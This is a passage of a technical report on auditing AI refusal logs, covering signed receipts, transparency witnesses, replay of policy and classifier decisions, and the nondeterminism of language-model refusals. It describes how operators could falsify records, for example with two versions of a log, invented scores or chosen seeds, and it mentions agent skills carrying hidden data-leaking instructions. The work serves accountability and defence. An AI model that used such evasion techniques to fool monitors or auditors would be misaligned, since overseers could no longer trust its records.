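An auditor can use a receipt to detect that an operator altered a record after registering it, because the altered record leads to a different root. If the auditor also knows when the service registered the record, the operator cannot backdate it. Likewise, if the service registered version 8's hash at 11 a.m., the operator had fixed the policy before noon.

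The operator does not have to send the service any sensitive content, because SCITT allows statements that contain only a hash of it. The receipt still reveals the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only notices of data breaches, where each receipt shows how many breaches came before. A receipt for a refusal could similarly reveal roughly how busy an AI service is.

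The protection starts only when the operator registers the record. Kamimura suggests registering events daily in a basic deployment, within minutes in a regulated one, and within seconds where the most assurance is needed. Daily registration seems too slow for a case like Grok's, because an operator facing a public outcry in the morning could alter that day's records until the evening.

A timestamp from an outside authority is a simpler alternative. The operator sends the authority a hash, and the authority returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. One timestamp on a Merkle root covers every record in the tree, so an operator could buy one an hour at little cost. The timestamp exposes backdating, because a record written later cannot be in the tree. But an operator could get timestamps for two conflicting versions of the same log, since the authority does not compare them.

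On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Operators who keep records for years therefore need to be able to replace a signature algorithm and protect old log heads again before the old algorithm fails.

### When a log has two versions

A log's operator can pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two versions of the log. Suppose a paying user complains about the 12:05 refusal. The operator shows the user a log in which version 7 stayed in force until 1:00, and shows the regulator another in which version 8 took over at noon. Both logs produce valid proofs and only grow. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss such a split view, and that people therefore have to trust the operator.

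The user and the regulator can expose the split by comparing signed heads. If both heads cover 5,000 records but have different roots, the operator has given them different logs. If one head covers more records than the other, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two, which the operator cannot produce. But a user and a regulator may never be in contact. Kamimura suggests that people who check logs routinely exchange heads, or that operators register events with several services or post evidence to a public ledger.

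Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that stores the last head it accepted from a log and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old. It needs few resources to run because it can store just one head per log and never needs to see the records. Mih requires a witness that finds a mismatch to refuse the head and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering rather than an error to retry.

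Valsorda's server requests signatures from three witnesses for each head and requires two, which adds less than a second. Any two pairs of the three witnesses share at least one member, so the log's operator can get two conflicting heads accepted only if some witness signs both, which an honest witness will not do. But one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the log. Geomys could in principle sign both heads itself and get one outside signature for each. Mih gives no credit for a witness run by the log's producer, and an auditor of refusals should do the same.

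Witness networks already exist for other kinds of log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians around the world. A single team, TrustFabric at Google, backs the network, so the 15 witnesses are not fully independent. The article stresses that witnesses do not check what log entries mean.

### RuntimeGuard-AI V2

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, August 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype that combines several of these tools and measures the overhead they add. The program applies a policy to each request and records the decision. It computes the policy's hash from the same source text that it runs, so software that calls it cannot attach version 7's label to version 8's rules. If server 3 had used this program and nobody had tampered with it, the hash for version 7 in record D-1042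 would mean that server 3 really had been slow to load version 8.

For each request, the program evaluates the policy, takes the next number in a sequence, writes a record that contains hashes in place of the prompt, and returns a signed receipt. If a write fails, the program stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. The receipt comes from the operator's own system, so it is weaker evidence than one from an independent transparency service. But a customer who keeps it can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. Beshane notes that the hashes do not hide content that is easy to guess.

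The receipt also states whether the record should survive a crash. Operating systems normally hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, and a power cut in between erases it. In buffered mode the program does not wait for the disk, and marks the receipt as not durable. In the two synchronised modes it waits until the operating system reports that it has saved the record. Beshane measured each mode on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

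| Mode | Median time per request | Slowest 1% took at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only, no record | 0.94 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 142 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Data synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 34.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Fully synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the program more than 100 times slower. Adding threads did not help, because the program writes records strictly in order. When it waited for the disk, it handled about 243 requests a second with one, four or eight threads, while the median wait per request rose from about 4 milliseconds to 32.

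Even so, many AI services could tolerate the delay. Grok's 4.4 million images in nine days averaged about six a second, and even 40 million requests would have come to only about 51 a second. A delay of 16 milliseconds is hard to notice when an image takes seconds to generate. An operator who used buffered records would give up a good deal of evidence to save very little time. However, Beshane's test ran on a single machine and left out network delays, so a real service would need its own measurements.

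The program also groups consecutive records made under the same policy into batches called epochs. It builds a Merkle tree for each epoch and signs a statement that includes the root, the number of records, the first and last sequence numbers and times, the policy's hash, and the hash of the previous statement, which links the epochs in a chain. Building and signing an epoch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Checking that a record belonged to an epoch took about 4 microseconds, and checking the signature took about 26 microseconds. The auditor has to get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because anyone who forges a log can include a key that matches the forged signatures.

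The original RuntimeGuard-AI was meant to do more than this by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. Beshane's earlier paper reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce. Beshane now describes the prototype's proof circuit as a dummy and has removed it. The circuit did not prove that a policy or model had run, and the signatures in the new version don't either. Proving that would require other methods, such as secure hardware.

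Beshane tested only one simple policy, which matches patterns in text, and did not run an AI model. Without outside witnesses, an operator could still keep two versions of the log, restore an older copy of it, or drop records before sealing them in an epoch. The program also takes the user's identity, the model's name and the time from the software that calls it, without checking them.

The tools in this section let an auditor establish that a record has not changed since the operator fixed it, but not that it was true when the operator wrote it. Suppose the operator cited version 7 in D-1042 only because that version fitted the score. The operator could hash the record, put it in a Merkle tree, register it within seconds and have three independent witnesses sign the head, and the record would still be false. Birkholz and colleagues warn in the SCITT architecture that registering a statement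 proves only that the issuer produced it, and Mih forbids operators to present a witnessed log as evidence that its contents are accurate.

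## Replaying refusals made by fixed rules

Replay can expose some false records that hashes, receipts and witnesses cannot. It works best for fixed rules, which here means rule files, thresholds and classifiers that always give the same result for the same input. Language models are harder to replay because their output is usually partly random.

### Where the method comes from

Computer scientists used replay to check untrusted machines long before anyone applied it to AI refusals. In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) ran software inside a simulated computer that logged every unpredictable input, such as a keystroke or a network message. An auditor could feed the same inputs to a trusted copy of the software and compare its behaviour with the log. The researchers caught cheats in the online game Counter-Strike this way, because a modified copy of the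 game behaves differently from an unmodified one given the same inputs.

Replaying everything a busy server did takes a lot of computing. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes a faster method for an auditor who has the program, an accurate trace of the requests and responses, and untrusted logs from the server. By running similar requests together, the software checked several web applications 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than running every request again. An auditor of refusals rarely has an accurate trace, because the operator usually supplies the requests, the refusals and the log. The auditor may therefore be replaying requests that nobody sent.

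*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) brought similar ideas into law. It proposed that an authority commit to its rules before deciding any cases, and later prove that each decision followed from them. People could then confirm that the authority had decided their case under rules that it fixed in advance and applied consistently, a property the paper called procedural regularity. By this standard, a refusal has to follow from the policy that applied at the time, not just from some policy the operator once had.

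### The replay procedure

To replay a refusal, the auditor does the following:

1. Check the operator's signature on the record, and check any receipt or outside timestamp.
2. Get the cited policy version, hash it, and compare the result with the hash in the record and the hash the operator published in advance.
3. Check the published schedule to see whether that version was in force, on that channel, at the logged time.
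4. Open the request. The operator supplies the prompt, its salt and any attachments, and the auditor checks them against the logged hashes.
5. Restore the state, including the account type, location, usage counters and stored answers to lookups. Load the logged code version and classifier.
6. Run the evaluator, the software that applies the policy, with its outside connections blocked.
7. Compare the new score, rule and decision with the logged ones.

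An auditor who ran the evaluator first might get a convincing match from a policy file or photograph that the operator had swapped. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) similarly checks evidence before applying the policy, in its case for AI agents that need permission for risky actions such as releasing new software. A central program collects signed evidence, for instance that the software passed its tests. It checks that each signature is valid, that the evidence belongs to this request and has not expired, and that nothing is missing. It then applies the policy using only the evidence that passed. Anyone with the log can recheck the decision later.

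By the time an auditor replays a refusal, the evidence behind it will have expired, so the auditor has to judge that evidence as of the time of the decision. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a system for recording and replaying what AI agents do, treats permissions this way. An action that an agent took under a permission at time 3 remains valid even if someone revokes the permission at time 5.

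If the signature or receipt fails, the auditor reports a damaged or altered record and has no reason to replay it. Otherwise there are three possible outcomes:

- Match: every check passes, and the replay gives the same score, rule and decision as the record.
- Mismatch: the auditor has everything the replay needs, but something disagrees. For example, the evaluator may grant the request, or the cited version may not have been in force.
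- Not replayable: something is missing, such as the photograph or the classifier's weights. A policy file with the wrong hash also leads to this outcome, because the right file is missing.

A mismatch can come from a bug or a lie. If a record can't be replayed, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal followed the stated policy, as with Zhao's verdict of "undecidable". But an operator who expects a mismatch has a reason to lose data needed for the replay, such as a photograph, so the auditor should report how many records could not be replayed and why. If 900 refusals out of 1,000 match and the other 100 can't be replayed, the operator should not be able to advertise a 100 per cent match rate.

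Reporting where a replay went wrong also helps. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes software that recomputes stored decisions about AI agents' actions and checks for four problems: missing evidence, a record whose contents no longer match its hash, a changed policy, and a risk result that has "materially drifted". Missing evidence would prevent a replay, while a changed risk result would be a reason to examine the classifier. The paper does not define "materially". An auditor should set a numerical tolerance for drift before starting, because it's tempting to widen it after seeing the results.

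### Replaying the invented record

Suppose the auditor replays refusal D-1042, which server 3 made at 12:05 and the operator attributed to policy version 7. The signature is valid, and the policy file, prompt and photograph match their hashes. Classifier version 4.2 again gives the request a score of 0.84. Policy version 7 refuses requests that score 0.80 or more, so the evaluator refuses under the same rule. An auditor who did not check the published schedule would report a match.

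But the schedule has version 8 in force from noon, with its higher threshold.

| | Version 7 (cited) | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| In force at 12:05 | No | Yes |
| Recomputed score | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Result of the replay | Refuse | Grant |

The outcome is therefore a mismatch. The policy that was supposed to be in force did not require the refusal, even if server 3 really did refuse the request using version 7.

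The auditor can test the possible explanations against other records. If server 3 was slow to load version 8, it should have refused every request that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 from noon until it loaded the new version. If it granted one at 12:03 with a score of 0.85, slow loading is a poor explanation. The server's clock may instead have been six minutes fast, so that the decision took place at 11:59, when version 7 was still in force. In that case, if the operator registers records within seconds, the receipt should show a time several minutes before the one in the record.

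Fatmi would prevent this problem by requiring all the servers that act for one customer to use the same policy version. If they cannot agree on one, they must deny or defer actions until they can. An image service that does not want to stop working during every update could instead announce a changeover, say from noon to 12:10, during which either version may apply. D-1042 would then pass. The changeover should be short, because the operator can choose between two policies while it lasts.

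The schedule also has to show whether a running version is in force. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a company's AI agent may take an action, must wait for human review or may not take it. The company can run a new rule in "shadow mode" before it governs live decisions. If an AI service logged the results of such a rule without labelling them, an auditor could mistake them for real refusals.

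Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested their system on 60,000 synthetic cases, some of which involved policies that changed over time. The full system was 98.9 per cent accurate and never wrongly allowed an action. When they removed temporal replay, which ties a request to the policy version in force when it was made, accuracy fell to 91.6 per cent and the system wrongly allowed nearly 7 per cent of cases.

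### Why the score has to be recomputed

The auditor ran the classifier on the original prompt and photograph because the operator wrote the logged score of 0.84 and could have falsified it. Using the logged score would have tested only whether 0.84 is at least 0.80. Suppose the request really scored 0.40, and the service refused it because of an undisclosed block on the user's account. The operator could log 0.84, and the refusal would appear to follow the rule. The operator could also have hidden the problem with D-1042 by logging 0.93, which is high enough under both versions. Running the classifier again can expose either false score.

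The policy's hash doesn't protect against this, because the score comes from somewhere else. VeriWeave Govern has the same two stages as the image service. Some actions require evidence, such as an approved change ticket, and a small trained model scores each piece of evidence e:

s(e) = σ(w·φ(e) + b)

Here φ(e) is a list of numbers that describe the evidence, such as whether it is signed and up to date. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts the evidence if the score reaches a threshold, which was 0.76 in the tests. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore promise the same decision on replay only if the request, the policy, φ and the threshold are all the same. The weights must be the same too. If a software update changes how φ describes a signature, the system can reach a different decision even though the policy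 file is unchanged.

A recomputed score may differ slightly from the original because processors can round and add numbers differently. A result of 0.8397 instead of 0.84 makes no difference to D-1042, but a small difference can matter close to the threshold. A logged score of 0.80 might be a rounded 0.796, and version 7 would grant a request scoring 0.796. Operators should log scores to more decimal places than the threshold has.

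### Replaying under a second version

Replaying a refusal under the cited version shows that this version could have produced it. To find out whether another version could have produced it too, the auditor has to replay it under that version as well. A request distinguishes versions 7 and 8 only if they disagree about it:

f(P₇, R, S) ≠ f(P₈, R, S)

Suppose the operator attributes 1,000 refusals to version 7, and all 1,000 match on replay. Replaying them under version 8 gives 970 refusals and 30 grants. Only those 30 are evidence of which version applied, because the other 970 would have been refused under either. They are good evidence, since version 8 would have granted all of them, provided the auditor has the right request and state. But reporting that 1,000 out of 1,000 matched would greatly overstate the case for version 7. A random sample of 50 refusals would miss all 30 about one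 time in five, so it is better to look for them deliberately, starting with the requests whose logged scores are between 0.80 and 0.90.

By replaying only refusals, an auditor can detect just one of the two possible false claims. Version 7 refuses everything that version 8 refuses, and more. If the operator ran version 7 and cited version 8, the 30 refusals would show it. If the operator ran version 8 and cited version 7, replaying the refusals would reveal no problem, because version 7 would also have produced every one of them. The evidence would be among the granted requests, since version 7 would have refused any that scored between 0.80 and 0.90. An auditor therefore needs to replay some grants even when the operator's claim is only about refusals.

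*RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) gives a real example of policies that partly overlap. The system it describes protects AI agents that use add-on packages called skills, which may contain hidden instructions to leak data. A gate made of ordinary code checks everything the agent tries to send. A general policy lists the permitted recipients and sets a total budget. A stricter policy for each task, called a ticket, also specifies the recipient the task needs, what the agent may send and how much.

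The researchers ran five sequences of requests through the gate under both policies. The gate's decisions differed on four of the sequences and matched on the fifth, a message to a recipient not on the general list. In the main experiment, the gate refused 1,473 requests under the tickets, and 798 of them were for recipients outside the general list. Either policy would have refused those 798, so only the other 675 could help an auditor tell which policy the gate was using.

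Two versions may also refuse the same request under different rules. The logged rule then distinguishes them, but it is weaker evidence than the logged decision, because the user saw the refusal and could contradict a false record of it, while only the operator knows which rule the system applied.

Operators could make these comparisons easier. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest that a company run a fixed set of test cases through each new policy version before activating it, and list the cases that the version would newly allow, review or deny. They call this a "decision diff". An auditor with such a list would know what kinds of request to look for in the log.

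If the second replay gives a different result, the auditor still has to find out why. In Fatmi's sample trace, the system deferred an email so that a person could approve it. Replaying the email with the same policy and state gave the same result. The system denied the email under a tighter policy, and also under the original policy with a different state. An auditor could not tell from the denial alone whether the policy or the state had changed. The safest approach is to change one of them at a time.

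### When replay is sound

Replay is sound if it reproduces the original decision whenever certain conditions hold. Fatmi and Rhodes and Kang give short proofs of this for their own systems, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state it as a formal proposition. In all three, the conditions are roughly that the evaluator is deterministic, it has no hidden inputs, and the state it used has been captured.

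The proofs are simple because a deterministic program that receives the same inputs must give the same result, though meeting the theorem's conditions is much harder. Rhodes and Kang go through the log one event at a time. The replay starts with the same permissions and environment as the original run. At each event, the program receives exactly the inputs in the record and treats them as it did before, so the replay reaches the same next state and, after the last event, the same final result.

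#### Hidden inputs

Rhodes and Kang construct a case in which a program reads an undeclared input. The record's hash covers only the declared inputs, so the record passes every check, yet the replay gives a different result. They point out that no checker can discover an undeclared input from the record alone.

In the image service, the hidden input might be a private list of banned accounts. If the auditor replays a refusal without the list, the evaluator grants the request, and the mismatch shows that an input is missing. But if the evaluator can still reach the list, it refuses again and the auditor sees a match, so the auditor should block outside connections before running it.

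#### Deterministic evaluation

An evaluator can give different results for the same inputs if it reads the clock, draws a random number or waits for another computer to respond. Fatmi recommends that the evaluator make no network requests and change no state while it decides. If a person has to approve an action, the system adds the approval to the state and then evaluates the action again. Refusals caused by a timeout or a crash still break the condition that the same inputs give the same result.

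The order of rules can also matter. Suppose one rule sends a request to human review and another forbids it. A program that stops at the first applicable rule will follow whichever comes first in the file. If the operator sorts the rules before hashing them, two policies that behave differently could then have the same hash. In VeriWeave Govern, a prohibition always overrides a review, and a review always overrides a permission, so the order makes no difference.

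#### Captured state

Rhodes and Kang divide inputs into those a replay can recompute, those somebody has to save at the time of the decision, and those nobody saved. The more a decision depends on the third kind, the less a replay can establish about it.

Usage counters are easy to overlook when an auditor replays a refusal. Some of Gao and colleagues' tickets allow an agent to send one document, so the gate permits the first attempt and refuses an identical second one. If the auditor replayed the second attempt alone, the gate would permit it. The auditor has to restore the count or replay the whole run in order.

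An operator could also make up the state. If the rule would refuse a request from a free account but not from a paying one, the operator could justify a refusal by logging a paying account as "free". In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, independent services sign the facts on which a decision depends. The payment company, for example, could sign the account's status at the time of the request, so that the operator could not choose it. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that such a signature proves only that the service vouched for the fact, and the service may be wrong or compromised. Under this design, the system also refuses any request that lacks required evidence, and an auditor needs a record of what was missing to replay such a refusal.

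When all these conditions hold, a replay under the cited policy will match if that policy made the decision, but a match does not prove that it did. Another policy may have refused the same request, or the operator may have invented a request that the cited policy refuses.

### Tests so far

The most impressive match rate comes from a replay test that left out refusals. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program that stands between an AI agent and a company's cloud servers. The agent proposes a change and gives a reason, and the program checks both before acting. In a test on 10,000 simulated proposals, the program carried out the 7,500 harmless ones and blocked the 2,500 unsafe ones. A separate script then used the log to reconstruct the 7,500 actions, and every one matched.

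He and Yu define replay as reproducing the action the program carried out, but a blocked proposal leads to no action. Their test therefore shows little about refusals, and some refusals would probably have been harder to replay. Fixed policy rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe proposals. The program blocked the other 175 because the agent's reason contradicted the current readings, for example when it proposed an emergency shutdown for overheating while the temperature was normal. An auditor would need the exact readings from that moment to replay one of these 175 refusals. He and Yu's formal record contains only a hash of the readings, so the operator would have to keep them elsewhere.

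RuntimeTickets is a better test because it included refusals. Gao and colleagues re-ran 3,009 decisions from 246 agent runs, under both the tickets and the general policy, and reproduced every one. They also recomputed the reason for each of the 1,473 refusals under the tickets, because the gate had logged the same explanation whether the general policy excluded a recipient or only the ticket did.

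| Reason for the refusal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Recipient outside the general list | 798 |
| Content failed the ticket's check | 395 |
| Recipient on the general list but not in the ticket | 206 |
| Amount over the ticket's limit | 73 |
| Gate could not read the content | 1 |

When several of a ticket's rules would each have blocked the same request, the researchers removed the content check and ran the decision again. If another rule still blocked the request, they gave that rule as the main reason. Otherwise, they gave the content check. They fixed this procedure in advance, which stopped them from picking whichever reason looked best. An auditor should ask an operator to do the same, since no single rule caused the refusal when two would each have been enough.

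The replay started from facts in the log, such as whether a document had passed the content check, and did not examine the documents again. For an image service, this would be like accepting the logged score of 0.84 and testing only the threshold. The gate's rules are also simpler than a classifier, and the researchers produced the logs themselves, so they had no motive to falsify them. In a separate test, they altered, cut short or swapped logs and audited the results 8,400 times, and their software never wrongly reported that an agent had kept to a rule.

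Wang tested a smaller set of 96 sample actions, including 24 that the system should block. The system made the right decision on all of them and kept what a replay would need. Wang's software also records actions that the agent never carries out, so the log includes blocked actions. When Wang removed the hashes and related protections, the system still made every decision correctly, but none of its records passed the check that their contents were unchanged. Without those protections, an operator can apply a policy correctly and be unable to prove it. Wang has not published the test cases or the exact thresholds, so nobody else can repeat the test.

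None of these researchers reports replaying refusals months after the system made them, which is when an auditor is likely to arrive. By then the operator may have replaced the classifier, the software libraries and the processors. Rhodes and Kang's prototype rejected every altered log in their tests, but they left measuring how well replay works after 30 days of storage to a later paper.

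## Replaying refusals made by a language model

A language model, unlike a fixed rule, may refuse a request and then answer it a minute later with nothing changed. So when an auditor replays a logged refusal, the record may still be true if the model answers, and the match may be luck if it refuses again. How strong the evidence from either result is depends on how often the model changes its decision.

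### Why the same request gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. Chat services often add some chance to make replies more varied, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the choice is greedy. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that most modern serving software adds a random number to each score and takes the highest total:

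chosen token = the token i with the highest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number. Suppose a reply could begin with "Sorry", which scores 5.6, or "Sure", which scores 5.0. Greedy decoding always gives "Sorry". At temperature 1, random numbers of 0.4 for "Sorry" and 1.3 for "Sure" would make the totals 6.0 and 6.3, so the reply would begin with "Sure". If these were the only two tokens, the model would start with "Sorry" about 65 per cent of the time at this temperature.

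The software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an operator who logs the seed can reproduce them. The scores are harder to reproduce because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

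In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues explained why a language model can give different replies to the same prompt, in an article on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), replies vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The team sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. When they changed three operations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were the same.

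Different processors and software versions can also change the scores. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only some of its parts, and the other requests in the batch can affect which ones.

### How often refusals flip

Most numerical differences change the wording of a reply but not the decision to refuse. According to msuiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the 1,000 replies in He's experiment were identical for their first 102 tokens. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that a refusal is usually recognisable within a few tokens. Models that reason at length before they answer may be less stable, because small differences have longer to grow before the decision.

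Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured the effect of batching on three small models at temperature 0. An automated scorer reported that 0.51 per cent of safety labels changed with the batch conditions. Kadadekar then read 63 of these apparent flips and found that only 17 were real. In most of the others, the model had rephrased a refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent, though it depends on one person's reading. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a higher rate for repeated greedy runs, with the refusal verdict flipping in 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases. Only 12 to 58 per cent of replies, depending on the model, were identical from run to run.

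Chance in the choice of tokens matters much more. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the five labels were not all the same, from the October 2026 revision:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
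|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

These figures overstate the risk for a single replay, because a prompt counts as flipped if even one of its five labels differs. The judge also caused at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 by giving different labels to identical text. Over all 20 settings, an average of 24.9 per cent of prompts flipped, but this fell to 17.8 per cent when partial answers were counted as compliance and to 11.4 per cent when they were counted as refusals. An auditor should therefore decide what counts as a refusal before running any replays.

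An average flip rate is little help in judging a particular refusal, because the flips were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen classed a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that standard, 89 per cent of the copyright prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable.

There is less evidence on larger commercial models. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) sent 300 requests, each in three wordings. Two Claude models behaved consistently 87 to 89 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 75 per cent of the time, but these figures combine the effects of wording and chance. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent. With about three replies to each request, such a rate could hardly occur, so this is not evidence that borderline requests are rare. All these models are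 smaller or older than those leading companies now run, so an auditor has to measure the flip rate of the system under audit.

### Exact replay

In an exact replay, the auditor runs the request again and requires the same reply, token for token. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for working out which AI agents or robots were responsible for an accident. Its exact replays use the original model weights, greedy decoding and a fixed seed, and run one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. Du and Chen require the last condition because they say handling requests together can change the result even in software designed to prevent it. For models hosted by another company, they accept repeated runs and a confidence interval instead. They tested Audita on maths problems and simulated robot accidents, but not on refusals.

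Even serial greedy runs can differ if the server reuses stored work. When a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one, most serving software saves time by reusing the intermediate results it cached for that text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests of this with a fixed seed and one request at a time. Every token repeated exactly with reuse turned off, but when it was on, a Qwen model's output differed from the recomputed version in 37.4 per cent of tasks, and in 82.5 per cent when the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each. Each task involved about ten requests to use software tools, so the figure for one refusal would probably be much lower. The contents of the cache are not part of the request, so an auditor with every logged input may still be missing them. The simplest remedy is to turn reuse off in both the live service and the replay.

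The hardware and software have to match as well. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose results outsiders can dispute and rerun. The service fixes the software package and driver version, and each signed receipt lists the type of processor. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic is not enough if the scheduler or cache gives it different inputs.

When all these conditions hold, a different reply means that some input, setting or part of the system differs from what the operator logged. The conditions must also have held when the system made the original decision, and for a busy public chatbot they usually did not. If an auditor reruns the chatbot's refusals with greedy decoding on an idle server, the results show only how the model behaves in that setup. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which presents a method for proving that a model's calculation was correct in a standard form, includes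 the same warning that proof of the standard replay is not evidence that the live run took place.

An operator could make the live service deterministic, but this can slow it down. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted operations like He's. When Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before, 22 labels changed again under standard vLLM and none changed in its batch-invariant mode. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed determinism to a batch cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a model's computation, can take up to 36 times as long, and proposes controlling how the server groups requests instead.

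Making only the refusal decision deterministic may be enough. Howard and colleagues built something close to this for another purpose. Their software starts each reply greedily and returns the greedy reply if it is a refusal. Otherwise it discards that start and samples a reply as usual. At a very high temperature of 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9 per cent of the refusals that seven models made under greedy decoding, and the new method preserved 98.3 per cent. The method added about 2 to 4 per cent to the typical response time for requests the models did not refuse. In a service that used this method, most refusals would no longer depend on the seed, so an auditor could replay them greedily.

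### Replay within a numerical tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues accept small numerical differences and measure whether they are larger than honest runs produce. Their method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The auditor feeds the request and the whole logged reply into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates scores for every position. Each position uses the logged text before it, so an early difference does not throw off the rest.
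2. The auditor regenerates the random numbers from the logged seed and finds the token that the trusted copy would have chosen at each position.
3. If the logged token is different, the auditor calculates how far its total fell short of the winner's:

   δ = (ℓ_winner + T·g_winner) − (ℓ_logged + T·g_logged)

4. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

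Suppose the logged reply begins with "Sorry", and the trusted copy gives "Sure" a total of 6.01 and "Sorry" 6.00. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. A gap of 3 would suggest that the service used different weights, a different prompt or a different seed.

In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to four bits. Subtler changes, such as storing the cache at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

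Refusals are often short. If each has 30 tokens, an auditor needs ten refusals to reach 300 tokens, and probably more, because the tokens in stock phrases like "I can't help with that" are easy to predict. The method is therefore better for checking which model produced a large set of refusals than which produced a single refusal.

The operator must also fix each seed before the request arrives. If a model refuses a request 20 per cent of the time, an operator who wants a refusal can try about five seeds to find one that produces it. The operator could prevent this by deriving each seed from the record's sequence number and a secret number it committed to in advance.

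Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive method that compares compressed "fingerprints" of the model's internal calculations. It detected four-bit compression from two tokens and needs no shared seed. But they warn that the fingerprints show only that a text and a set of calculations are consistent, not that the model chose the text. An operator could type "Sorry, I can't help with that", run it through the real model and get perfect fingerprints for a refusal the model never made.

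Both methods require access to the weights and the full prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that would cover hidden prompts without revealing the weights.

### Repeated runs

An auditor who can't reproduce the original conditions can only run the request many times and estimate how often the model refuses. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each run as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure, and uses up to 100 runs per prompt. In a first test, harmful replies and other failures made up about 5.5 per cent of runs at temperature 0 and 7.6 per cent at temperature 1. An auditor can estimate a refusal probability in the same way, using the service's own temperature and other settings.

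Suppose an operator says that a chatbot refused a request under its current configuration (its weights, system prompt and settings), but an auditor suspects that an older system prompt was still in use. When the request is rerun, the model refuses 18 out of 20 times under the current configuration and 4 out of 20 times with the older prompt.

| Logged decision | Probability under the cited configuration | Probability under the older one | What one record favours |
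|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 18/20 = 0.90 | 4/20 = 0.20 | Cited, by a factor of 4.5 |
| Answered | 2/20 = 0.10 | 16/20 = 0.80 | Older, by a factor of 8 |

The factor of 4.5 is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the logged decision under the cited configuration divided by its probability under the other. If the auditor considered both configurations equally likely beforehand, one refusal raises the probability of the cited configuration to about 82 per cent, which is useful but far from conclusive.

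The evidence grows quickly over several records if the decisions are independent, because the auditor can multiply the ratios:

total ratio = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ)

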